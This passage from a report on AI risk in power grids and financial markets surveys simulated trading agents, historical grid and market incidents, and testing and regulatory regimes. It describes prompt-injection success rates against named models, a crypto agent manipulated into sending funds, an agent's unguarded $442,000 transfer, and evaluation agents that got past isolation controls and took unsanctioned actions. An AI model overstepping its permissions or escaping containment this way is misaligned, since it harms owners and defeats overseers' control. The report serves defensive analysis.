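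The loss limit worked because it stopped an agent from trading. A stop-loss order, which sells the shares after a loss, had the opposite effect. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half because each group of forced sales triggered the next. These results assume that every agent has the same working control. The simulated market also contains few kinds of trader, so real buyers might step in sooner or leave altogether.

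Published designs rarely include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Code had been released for seven of them, and none of it enforced a loss limit outside the model. The released programs cannot place orders until they are connected to a trading account, and a firm that connects one could add these limits at the same time.

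None of the three trading studies tested GPT-6 Sol, which TradingAgents now uses by default. A newer model may be less likely to accept an unsourced headline, but the evidence on prompt injection gives little reason to rely on that. Wang and Saxena cite tests of general-purpose agents in which hidden instructions succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, attacks refined against other targets and then reused succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro.

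## Recorded incidents in grids and markets

The largest recorded failures of power grids and markets involved relays, remote controls and programs that follow fixed rules, all much simpler than language-model agents. These incidents are still useful evidence because they show how quickly real failures spread and what stopped them. The table marks where a learned model played a part.

| Incident | Automation that mattered | Learned model involved? |
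|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of circuit breakers | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware that operated breakers | None reported |
| Poland, 2025 | Scripts that damaged control equipment | Only as a probable tool for writing some of the malware |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Automatic protection of generators | None among the causes identified |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A selling program and high-frequency traders | None identified as a cause |
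| Knight Capital, 2012 | An order system running obsolete code | No |
| False Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Probably programs that trade on news | Not established |
| Two cryptocurrency losses, reported in 2025 and 2026 | AI agents that could send money | Yes |

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian distribution companies within half an hour of one another, and more than 225,000 customers lost power. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from a US government response team, reports that the attackers used genuine login details, obtained by unknown means, to open circuit breakers remotely. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. A great deal of mathematical research has studied false data injection, in which attackers falsify measurements, but these attackers did not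 need it because the breakers responded to what looked like ordinary commands.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware operated the breakers itself and disconnected a transmission substation. Part of Kyiv and its surroundings lost power for more than an hour, a loss equal to about a fifth of the city's consumption, according to *Industroyer*, an entry in a collection of cyber incidents kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. The malware could keep breakers open even while operators tried to close them from the control room. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, notes that operators could overcome this by working manually.

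Experts disagreed about how dangerous the malware was. The security company ESET called it the biggest threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Dragos judged that even an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days. Dragos's estimate seems reasonable for a grid whose staff can still operate substations by hand. A utility that relied more on automatic control and kept fewer trained crews would probably take longer to recover.

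### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Distribution companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, found that the attackers' level of access also put generation at risk. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. This fits the simulations of coordinated demand attacks, in which a well-run grid absorbed small disturbances without a cascade.

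The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Antivirus software missed the malware, but a second security program detected changes to decoy files it had planted and stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where the malware was already running. A slightly modified version of the malware failed later that day. Signs of intrusion dated back to March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for all of them.

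AI appears in the Polish investigation only as a tool. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company with a destructive script, and a language model probably wrote one of the script's functions. The function's comments made no sense, and its method of overwriting files, apparently chosen for speed, was slower than overwriting them completely.

#### An attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

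The attackers disrupted physical operations more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They were active in its network from about 5:30 to 10:10 in the morning. At about 7:00 a steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down, which interrupted the joint production of heat and power. Operators began recovery about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The operators restored the controllers from program backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* took more than three months to complete.

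The company first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. Evidence was scarce, partly because the attackers had damaged the device they entered through, and partly because the operators' quick repair had erased the controllers' logs. CERT Polska therefore recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Saving a copy of the logs before resetting equipment would also help investigators, but in winter a company might reasonably prioritise the heating.

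Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. The disagreement matters for a threat model because different groups may have different goals and skills, but it matters less for the defences, since decoy files and saved programs work against either group.

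### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was far larger than any of these attacks, and investigators have found no attacker behind it. It cut off all demand on both mainland grids, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

The cause was high voltage. Voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, voltage rises and may trigger the protection on the next generator.

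ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European transmission operators, and the Spanish government's account in La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025) give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Power oscillates; operators calm the oscillations, but their measures raise voltage |
| From 12:32 | Voltage rises quickly |
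| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The system collapses |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds, about 8% of the demand Spain lost. Smaller generators, including household solar systems, also disconnected.

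People could not react fast enough. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The grid operator had also ordered another power station to start, which would have taken an hour and a half.

Automatic defences didn't stop the cascade either. Load shedding disconnected customers as designed, but ENTSO-E concludes that it could not prevent a blackout caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. Load shedding was the main reason that a large grid survived the simulated demand attacks, so those results may not apply to high-voltage cascades.

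#### Why there was so little margin

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting causes. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants controlled voltage less than the rules required. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420.

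Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. If many generators disconnect at similar voltages, a small rise in voltage can remove a large amount of generation at once, much as shared selling thresholds can trigger many sales at once in a fire sale. Better settings and automatic voltage control would help whether the first disturbance came from a fault, an attacker or a bad forecast.

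More than 75 people in six teams examined the grid operator, control centres and power stations for signs of a cyberattack. They found no evidence that one had caused the blackout, but they found security weaknesses that could create risks in future. According to La Moncloa, some of the data for the wider Spanish inquiry was incomplete or contradictory, and some never arrived. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the European panel's final report on missing data about the early disconnections, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that a lack of cooperation by some organisations in Spain limited the panel's findings. These gaps leave some doubt about why particular generators disconnected, but they are no reason to assume an attack, because the known weaknesses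 in voltage control explain the cascade.

### Flaws in solar inverters

An attacker could also disturb a grid through household solar systems. These systems use inverters to convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, and many owners and manufacturers manage the inverters through cloud platforms. In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in inverters and related platforms from three large manufacturers, some of which could have let an attacker take control of devices.

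The disclosure is evidence of exposure but records no harm. Researchers found the flaws and reported them so that the manufacturers could fix them. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the risk, because one flaw in a platform that manages a million inverters could matter more than 45 flaws that each affect a single device. To estimate the possible damage, an analyst would need to know how much generation an attacker could switch at once and how much reserve the grid held at that moment.

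### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Markets have failed as quickly as the Iberian grid, but have usually recovered much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on worries about European debt. At 2:32 a fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, in 75,000 contracts whose value follows the overall market. In a joint report that September, the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, put this program at the centre of the crash.

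The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This created a feedback loop. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts rapidly among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new investor wants to buy. The regulators found that high-frequency traders did trade this way. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

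The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because buyers had withdrawn, and some traded for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash.

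#### How much did one spoofer contribute?

The exchange operator, CME, disputed the regulators' emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. But daily volume is a poor measure of the effect, because many of those trades came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves. The number of contracts other investors were willing to buy at that moment mattered more.

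In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the flash crash of 6 May 2010 by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC, his spoof sell orders that day were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the order book. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish how much of the fall he had caused.

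Sarao switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, which suggests he didn't play a large role in it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the order records and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original explanation was more consistent with the data. His orders may still have slightly weakened a nervous market, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

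### Knight Capital's faulty software

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without being attacked. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, engineers had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order-handling servers. On the eighth, a setting reused by the new code activated an obsolete function, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the system traded about 397 million shares.

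The firm's system had sent 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same error on those servers. The losses continued until the firm stopped the system.

Even simple software could cause this fault if it had permission to trade and no working limit on its losses. A learned trading model with the same permission could lose money just as quickly. Its mistake might also be harder to find than an obsolete function, which engineers can trace in the code, because a model may fail only on certain inputs. An independent limit that stops all orders after an unusual loss would work in both cases, as the loss limit did in the simulated market of language-model agents.

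### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within a few minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

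The speed suggests that programs reading the news sold shares or withdrew offers to buy them. But people can also react to such a headline within seconds, and public records do not show how much of the selling each group did. They also do not show whether any of the programs used a learned model or simply searched for words such as "explosion". The incident is therefore evidence that false text can move a market, but it provides little information about how a particular type of AI would respond.

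Waiting for a second source would probably have helped, since no other agency could confirm the explosions. Checking the sender would not have, because the message came from the agency's real account. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, waiting for a second source was also the most effective control against false news. That market fell much further than the real one, but it had far fewer buyers and no official denial.

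### Losses by AI agents

Two later losses did involve AI agents with access to money. Na and colleagues cite both as evidence that attacks and errors in autonomous trading already cost money. The losses are documented in news reports and an entry in a public incident database, which are weaker evidence than the official investigations of the flash crash and Knight Capital.

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that deals in cryptocurrency, transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, to an attacker. Na and colleagues attribute the loss to adversarial inputs that steered the agent. However, they cite a headline from The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reporting that the hacker had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. The incident database also describes fraudulent prompts sent through the dashboard. On this evidence, the attacker had to break into the dashboard before giving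 the agent instructions, whereas anyone can hide instructions in a public post. Stronger login security could have stopped the break-in, and a limit on transfers could have reduced the loss even after it.

In the second case, an agent belonging to an OpenAI employee accidentally sent $442,000 to someone who had asked for money, according to a 2026 headline from the news site Cointelegraph. Na and colleagues describe the transfer as an unguarded action, not an attack. In either case, the agent should need separate approval for any large payment. Cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible, so the agent's owner cannot rely on an exchange to cancel a mistake the way exchanges cancelled trades after the flash crash.

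Both cases concern money leaving one owner's account. Neither shows that an agent's mistake can spread through a market.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

None of the grid incidents above involved a known attack on a learned model that controls a grid, but this is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Only three of the incidents were established attacks, and two of those happened in 2015 and 2016, when grids used much less AI. Even if half of all attacks on grids targeted a learned model, there would be a one in eight chance that none of three independent attacks did.

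Victims may also fail to recognise an attack on a model. Staff at the second Polish plant mistook a turbine shutdown for a contractor's error, although the attackers had left controllers locked and equipment damaged. A corrupted demand forecast might show up only as an unusually large forecasting error, which utilities already see from time to time. Companies that discover an attack may keep it secret to protect their reputation or an investigation. Utilities could make later investigations easier by saving the inputs and outputs of their forecasting and control models.

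Published reviews share these gaps because they depend on what victims and investigators disclose. In *Cybersecurity and Resilience of Smart Grids*, Jørgensen and Ma (2026) reviewed incidents up to 2025 and found that recent ones more often involve long-lasting access, ransomware or successful detection than large public outages. They used only English sources and did not formally assess the quality of each one. The shift could mean that defences have improved, or that investigators now notice and publish intrusions that would once have gone unrecorded.

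Incidents involving older automation are a reasonable guide to how failures would spread after an AI system took a wrong action, and to whether people would have time to intervene. A generator that disconnects too early, for example, has the same effect on the grid whether the command came from a relay or a learned model. These incidents are a poor guide to how often an attacker could make a learned model take a wrong action, because relays don't read documents that an attacker could falsify, and Knight's order system had no training data to poison.

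## Testing and rules before deployment in the energy sector

A utility that tests a model before using it can find weaknesses that might otherwise become clear only after an incident, if at all. Public work on such tests for energy AI is recent. Security agencies published detailed advice in December 2025, and the US government opened two testbeds in 2026, but utilities don't have to follow the advice or use the testbeds. North America's binding rules mostly protect the computers around a model. The EU will require tests of some models themselves starting in December 2027.

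### Mjölnir: attacks on a submitted model

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response (CESER) launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CESER, 2026). Users upload a model that supports grid operations, planning or management and run various attacks on it. They then get estimates of how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to reveal sensitive data, and of how it performs during failures or compromises. A utility choosing between two forecasting products could compare how easily each is misled.

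Utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and other "qualified organizations" can use the testbed. CESER does not name the attacks or mention any plan to publish results. Readers can learn little from a score unless they know which attack was used. In the grid-control experiments by Tjhay and colleagues, for example, an agent coped well with random errors but failed much sooner against an attacker that learned when to interfere.

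There is good reason to keep a product's weaknesses secret while its supplier fixes them. Publishing only the classes of attack tested, and what each simulated attacker knew and could change, would reveal much less but still let outsiders judge how demanding the tests are.

### Stormbreaker: language models and agents

A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as on the model. In July 2026, CESER (2026) announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for language models and agents. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model and keeps the tasks fixed. Stormbreaker's users can also change the instructions, prompts, guidance for particular skills, tools and simulated environment.

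One of its two methods, configuration transfer, changes one or more of these parts and measures the effect. Suppose an assistant gives safe advice in 46 of 50 simulated line faults, but in only 31 after its supplier adds a tool that retrieves old incident reports. If nothing else has changed, the new tool is the likely cause. The other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the model fails, for instance by adding more simultaneous alarms.

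Nobody can test every combination. Three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and three environments make 180 configurations, and running each 50 times would take 9,000 runs. A utility would do best to start with the configuration it plans to use and repeat the tests whenever a part changes. Limit discovery could also miss cases where one false document misleads the agent in an easy scenario, because an attack does not have to make the task look harder.

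Stormbreaker is for much the same users as Mjölnir, and they can arrange access or a demonstration by email. CESER does not mention publishing the results either. Users can also measure how well a language model would help an attacker, which is a separate question from whether a utility's own assistant is safe to use.

An agent may also act outside the test. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the power-industry consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes two cases from 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how a grid assistant would behave, but they are a good reason to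 give a testbed no connection to working equipment.

### DerGuard and tests of resilience

Saman Zonouz leads the DerGuard project at Georgia Tech and a laboratory that studies how AI can protect power systems. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes two of the laboratory's projects but does not state whether either is DerGuard. One combines AI with detailed knowledge of grid operations to detect attacks in near real time. The other looked for security weaknesses in solar inverters and similar devices.

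The laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems, and Zonouz warns that some AI tools meant to protect a grid give attackers new targets. Zonouz therefore aims for a grid that keeps operating safely when its AI fails.

Testing resilience requires a different test from Mjölnir, which measures whether an attack makes a model give a wrong answer. A resilience test would start from the wrong answer and follow its effects. For example, engineers could give a simulated control room a demand forecast that is 10% too low and check whether the reserves and staff could cover the shortfall. This would also give some protection against attacks nobody has thought of, since the test does not depend on how the forecast went wrong.

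### The advice from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies covers machine learning, language models and agents in operational technology. It advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. If AI is the better choice, they should test it on dedicated test infrastructure, starting with simple simulations that can be changed quickly. They should then test it on more realistic systems, including real hardware, that are still separate from the working grid. The AI should enter production only after enough of these tests, and testing should continue there.

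The agencies prefer designs in which the operational technology (OT) network pushes data to the AI system. If a maintenance model receives copies of temperature readings through a one-way connection, an attacker who takes over the model has no permanent route back to the equipment. The attacker could still falsify the model's recommendations, so staff need another way to check them.

The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass a failed model. Staff need to keep practising manual work, because relying on AI can erode the skills they would need to take over.

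#### False alarms in a maintenance model

CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks 1,000 generators, of which ten are about to fail. It detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. Staff receive about 59 alarms, of which only nine are real, so they could learn to ignore the model even though it sounds accurate.

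The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a similar model, which is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed in the assessment is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could do more damage, so a real assessment should set a limit on missed failures too.

Another voluntary tool, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), helps utilities match the depth of their review to the possible consequences. A utility first assesses opportunities and risks, then can either stop or continue to detailed planning.

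#### Why language models should not make safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing injuries or damaged equipment. Their main reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer. An operator who believes it might run equipment in an unsafe state or halt production unnecessarily. They also warn that AI decisions can tie processes more closely together, which raises the risk of a cascading failure. They add that people may struggle to find and correct an error they cannot explain.

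These are arguments from how the technology works, but the successful attacks on agents in the simulated nuclear control room give them some support.

#### Practical objections

BP, Cisco, four security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance. The published text does not record any objections they raised, but it describes several difficulties for operators and suppliers. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats. Some new devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, while the guidance encourages operators to ask for products that work without one.

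Speed is a harder problem. The Iberian blackout unfolded too quickly for a person to have reviewed a series of proposed actions. The agencies warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice. For the fastest tasks, conventional protection with fixed limits seems a better safeguard than human approval.

The line between advice and a safety decision is also unclear. EPRI's control-room assistant has begun to suggest basic actions, which a person must carry out. If a hurried operator nearly always accepts these suggestions, the language model strongly influences safety even though the operator formally decides. A utility could test for this by giving operators deliberately wrong advice in a simulator and counting how often they reject it.

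Tired operators make mistakes too, and an assistant could prevent some of them. Testing whether it does would require comparing operators with and without the assistant, both in normal conditions and under attack. Good average performance would not be enough if the assistant made rare but catastrophic errors more likely.

### What is binding

Required security controls, such as limits on who can log in, make attacks harder, while required tests check how a system behaves. A utility can comply fully with the security controls and still know little about whether its model gives good advice.

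| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone test the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir and Stormbreaker | Voluntary | No; they offer tests |
| CISA guidance and the Idaho workbook | Voluntary | No; the CISA guidance recommends tests |
| North American security standards | Binding on the companies they cover | No; some changes require a test of security controls |
| New York's 2026 order | Binding on 12 utilities | No; utilities must disclose their testing practices |
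| EU AI Act, for safety components | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, from that date |

### AI tools under the North American rules

NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which bind many of the companies that run the high-voltage grid and larger power stations. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can enforce them. The standards have no separate category for AI. According to a FERC rule in the Federal Register (2025), companies must identify the computer systems that could affect the grid and rate them as high, medium or low impact, depending on their functions and the risk they pose. Systems with higher ratings must meet stricter security requirements.

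An AI program that controls generators would therefore probably count as part of a rated system. An office chatbot might fall outside the standards, unless it can access such a system or protected information about one.

#### What the 2026 audits found

On 13 October 2026, FERC staff reported on that year's CIP audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the staff found that AI tools are increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover, and that companies generally control these tools but differ in how they handle the tools' access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that the staff call them "super intelligence" tools but give ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples.

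The report links these tools to three existing requirements of CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access. They cover authorising access to a company's systems (R4), withdrawing that access (R5) and controlling access to protected information (R6). *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* (Barber, 2026) describes this information as sensitive data that could allow unauthorised access to the grid; a single network address with no context does not count.

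If an engineer gives an assistant a protected diagram of a control centre's network, and the assistant keeps it and uses it to answer a contractor's questions, the contractor can learn what the diagram contains without opening the file. The company would need to control what the assistant can retrieve for each user, as well as who can open the original. However, none of the three requirements covers whether the assistant's answers are correct.

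The audits covered only several companies and their details are not public, so they cannot show how common such tools are across the industry. The staff report also creates no new standard. Its predecessor, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), notes that such reports do not bind the Commission. The practices that staff recommend beyond the mandatory standards are voluntary.

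#### When a supplier updates the model

CIP-010-4, the standard on configuration changes, requires companies to keep a baseline record of their medium- and high-impact systems, including software versions, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise changes to this baseline. For high-impact systems, they must normally test a change before relying on it, to confirm that it has not weakened required security controls. A model could pass this test and still produce worse forecasts than the previous version.

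Whether an update triggers these duties depends partly on where the model runs. Installing a new version on a utility's own rated system would probably change the baseline. But Ampyx Cyber argues that a supplier can update a model on its own servers without changing the utility's baseline. Operators would then see different recommendations under the same product name.

The consultancy suggests reopening a review when an AI tool gets a new model version, new permissions or access to another data source, or when the point of human approval changes. It sells compliance services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but any of these changes could invalidate an earlier test. A utility could also contractually require the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until testing is complete.

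Rules on suppliers may become stricter. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to propose new or revised standards on supply-chain risks within 18 months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). The deadline is therefore about March 2027. The order concerns gaps in supply-chain security generally, and the new standards may not require anyone to test an AI model.

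#### Systems that look unimportant separately

The 2026 audits also found two arrangements in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled several operators' generation from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, although the combined systems met the criteria for medium impact. FERC did not attribute this mistake to AI. But if one supplier's model controlled many small solar farms, separate ratings could hide the risk of a common-mode failure in the same way.

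The CIP standards also exclude most local distribution equipment, where some utilities already let AI act automatically. In the United States, state regulators have more authority over this equipment. New York's regulators ordered an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September 2026. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports their concern that increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

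Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes an order that gave twelve electricity, gas and water utilities until 16 November, unless they received an extension, to report every use of AI in their operations, including its purpose and the level of human oversight. They also had to disclose their practices for testing AI systems before deployment and for overriding them. The order requires a utility that does no such testing to disclose this, but does not require it to start. Arizona opened a broader inquiry in March 2026 and has so far gathered information from utilities.

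### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. Under the Act's 2024 text, such components directly protect equipment, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count. A model that warns when a transformer is dangerously overheating would probably qualify, but an ordinary demand forecast probably would not, even though a bad forecast can lead an operator to disconnect customers.

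The main duties for these systems do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). High-risk AI in certain regulated products has until 2028. The whole Act is expected to take effect that year, according to the European Parliament's timeline (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

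From December 2027, suppliers of these safety components must test them before sale or first use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act's security duties cover several attack classes studied in research, including data poisoning and altered inputs. Suppliers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. Utilities that use the systems must monitor them, keep their logs and assign trained people to oversee them.

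The Act sets no universal pass mark, such as a maximum error under attack, and suppliers of infrastructure AI can normally assess their own compliance. The value of the required test therefore depends heavily on which thresholds and attacks each supplier chooses. A utility could ask to see both before buying and repeat the most important tests with its own data.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a safety component in early 2027 might therefore use it for years without the tests required of newer systems. A supplier's update can change how a model responds to an attack even if it is too small to end the exemption.

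## Testing and supervision before deployment in finance

Finance has three types of test that could reveal weaknesses in AI systems, although all three are older than language-model agents. Firms validate their models before using them, hired testers attack firms' live systems, and supervisors run stress tests to see how a large group of firms would react to the same shock. The EU AI Act's testing duties, due in December 2027, will also cover AI that scores people's credit, but not AI that detects fraud.

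| Test | What it covers | A problem it could find | A problem it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | One model at one firm | A credit model that altered but valid applications can fool | Many firms' models selling at once |
| Threat-led penetration test | One firm's live systems and staff | A stolen password that gives access to a model's training data | A false news report that misleads a model without any break-in |
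| System-wide stress test | Many firms under one shock | Sales by some firms that force others to sell | A flaw that the chosen scenario does not trigger |

### Validating one model

Validators should be independent of the team that built the model. They check its data and assumptions, test it on cases it was not trained on, and set limits on its use. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing model risk at banks apply to all types of model. In a letter to Parliament, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability wrote that supervisors have since discussed with the largest firms how to apply the principles to AI (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The topics included overfitting (learning accidental patterns in past data), independent validation and monitoring after deployment.

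One long-established check compares a model's predicted losses with actual ones. If a model estimates the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days, the bank should exceed it two or three times over 250 trading days. Under the traditional international standard, up to four times is acceptable, and supervisors presume the model is wrong if there are ten or more. The check is fairly weak over a single year. If the bank actually exceeds the estimate on 2% of days, the model still has about a 44% chance of staying within the acceptable range.

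Validators can also attack the model themselves, provided they use records that could really occur, and they can test agents on simulated tasks. *From prompts to payments* describes an agent that completed a series of cash-management tasks and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. This is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if every bank used a similar agent. An agent that delays payments to conserve cash may serve its own bank well, but payments would stop if all banks waited for one another to pay first.

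### Penetration tests on live systems

A threat-led penetration test starts from intelligence about who is likely to attack a particular firm. Specialists use this intelligence to write realistic attack scenarios, and a separate team of testers tries to carry them out on the firm's live systems. Only a few employees know about the test, so it also shows whether the rest notice an intrusion and respond. Afterwards the firm reviews the results with the testers and plans its repairs.

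The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both largely set out how to organise tests that supervisors wanted firms to undergo. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

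These tests could reveal that an intruder can reach a fraud model's training records or change a payment agent's instructions. They are less suited to measuring how the model would then behave, because testers cannot poison a live fraud model without putting customers' money at risk. A firm could cover this gap by tampering with an isolated copy of the model instead. The test's value also depends on its scenario, since a test about stealing customer records may never touch the trading models.

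British authorities and firms have begun to add AI to such exercises. Breeden's letter mentions two published scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. It also mentions work to include AI in other cyber and operational tests. The published scenarios treat AI as the attacker's tool, so a bank could prepare well for both and still have a credit model that is easy to fool.

### Stress tests of the whole system

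In an ordinary stress test, supervisors give each bank the same hypothetical recession and calculate whether it would have enough capital to survive. A system-wide test also tracks how firms' reactions affect one another. The Bank of England ran one in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The Bank described a severe market shock and collected the firms' planned responses. It then told them how their combined responses would change market conditions and let them revise their plans.

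In the exercise, some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. Each fund's plan could look sensible on its own, and the conflict became visible only when the Bank compared both sides' plans.

#### A savings agent that passes validation

The same problem can arise with an AI agent that works as intended. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion in cash, and can raise another £300 million a day by selling bonds. A technology company offers savers an agent that moves their money to whichever account pays the most interest. The agent passes validation because it chooses the account with the highest rate on every test date, follows its instructions and never sends money to the wrong place.

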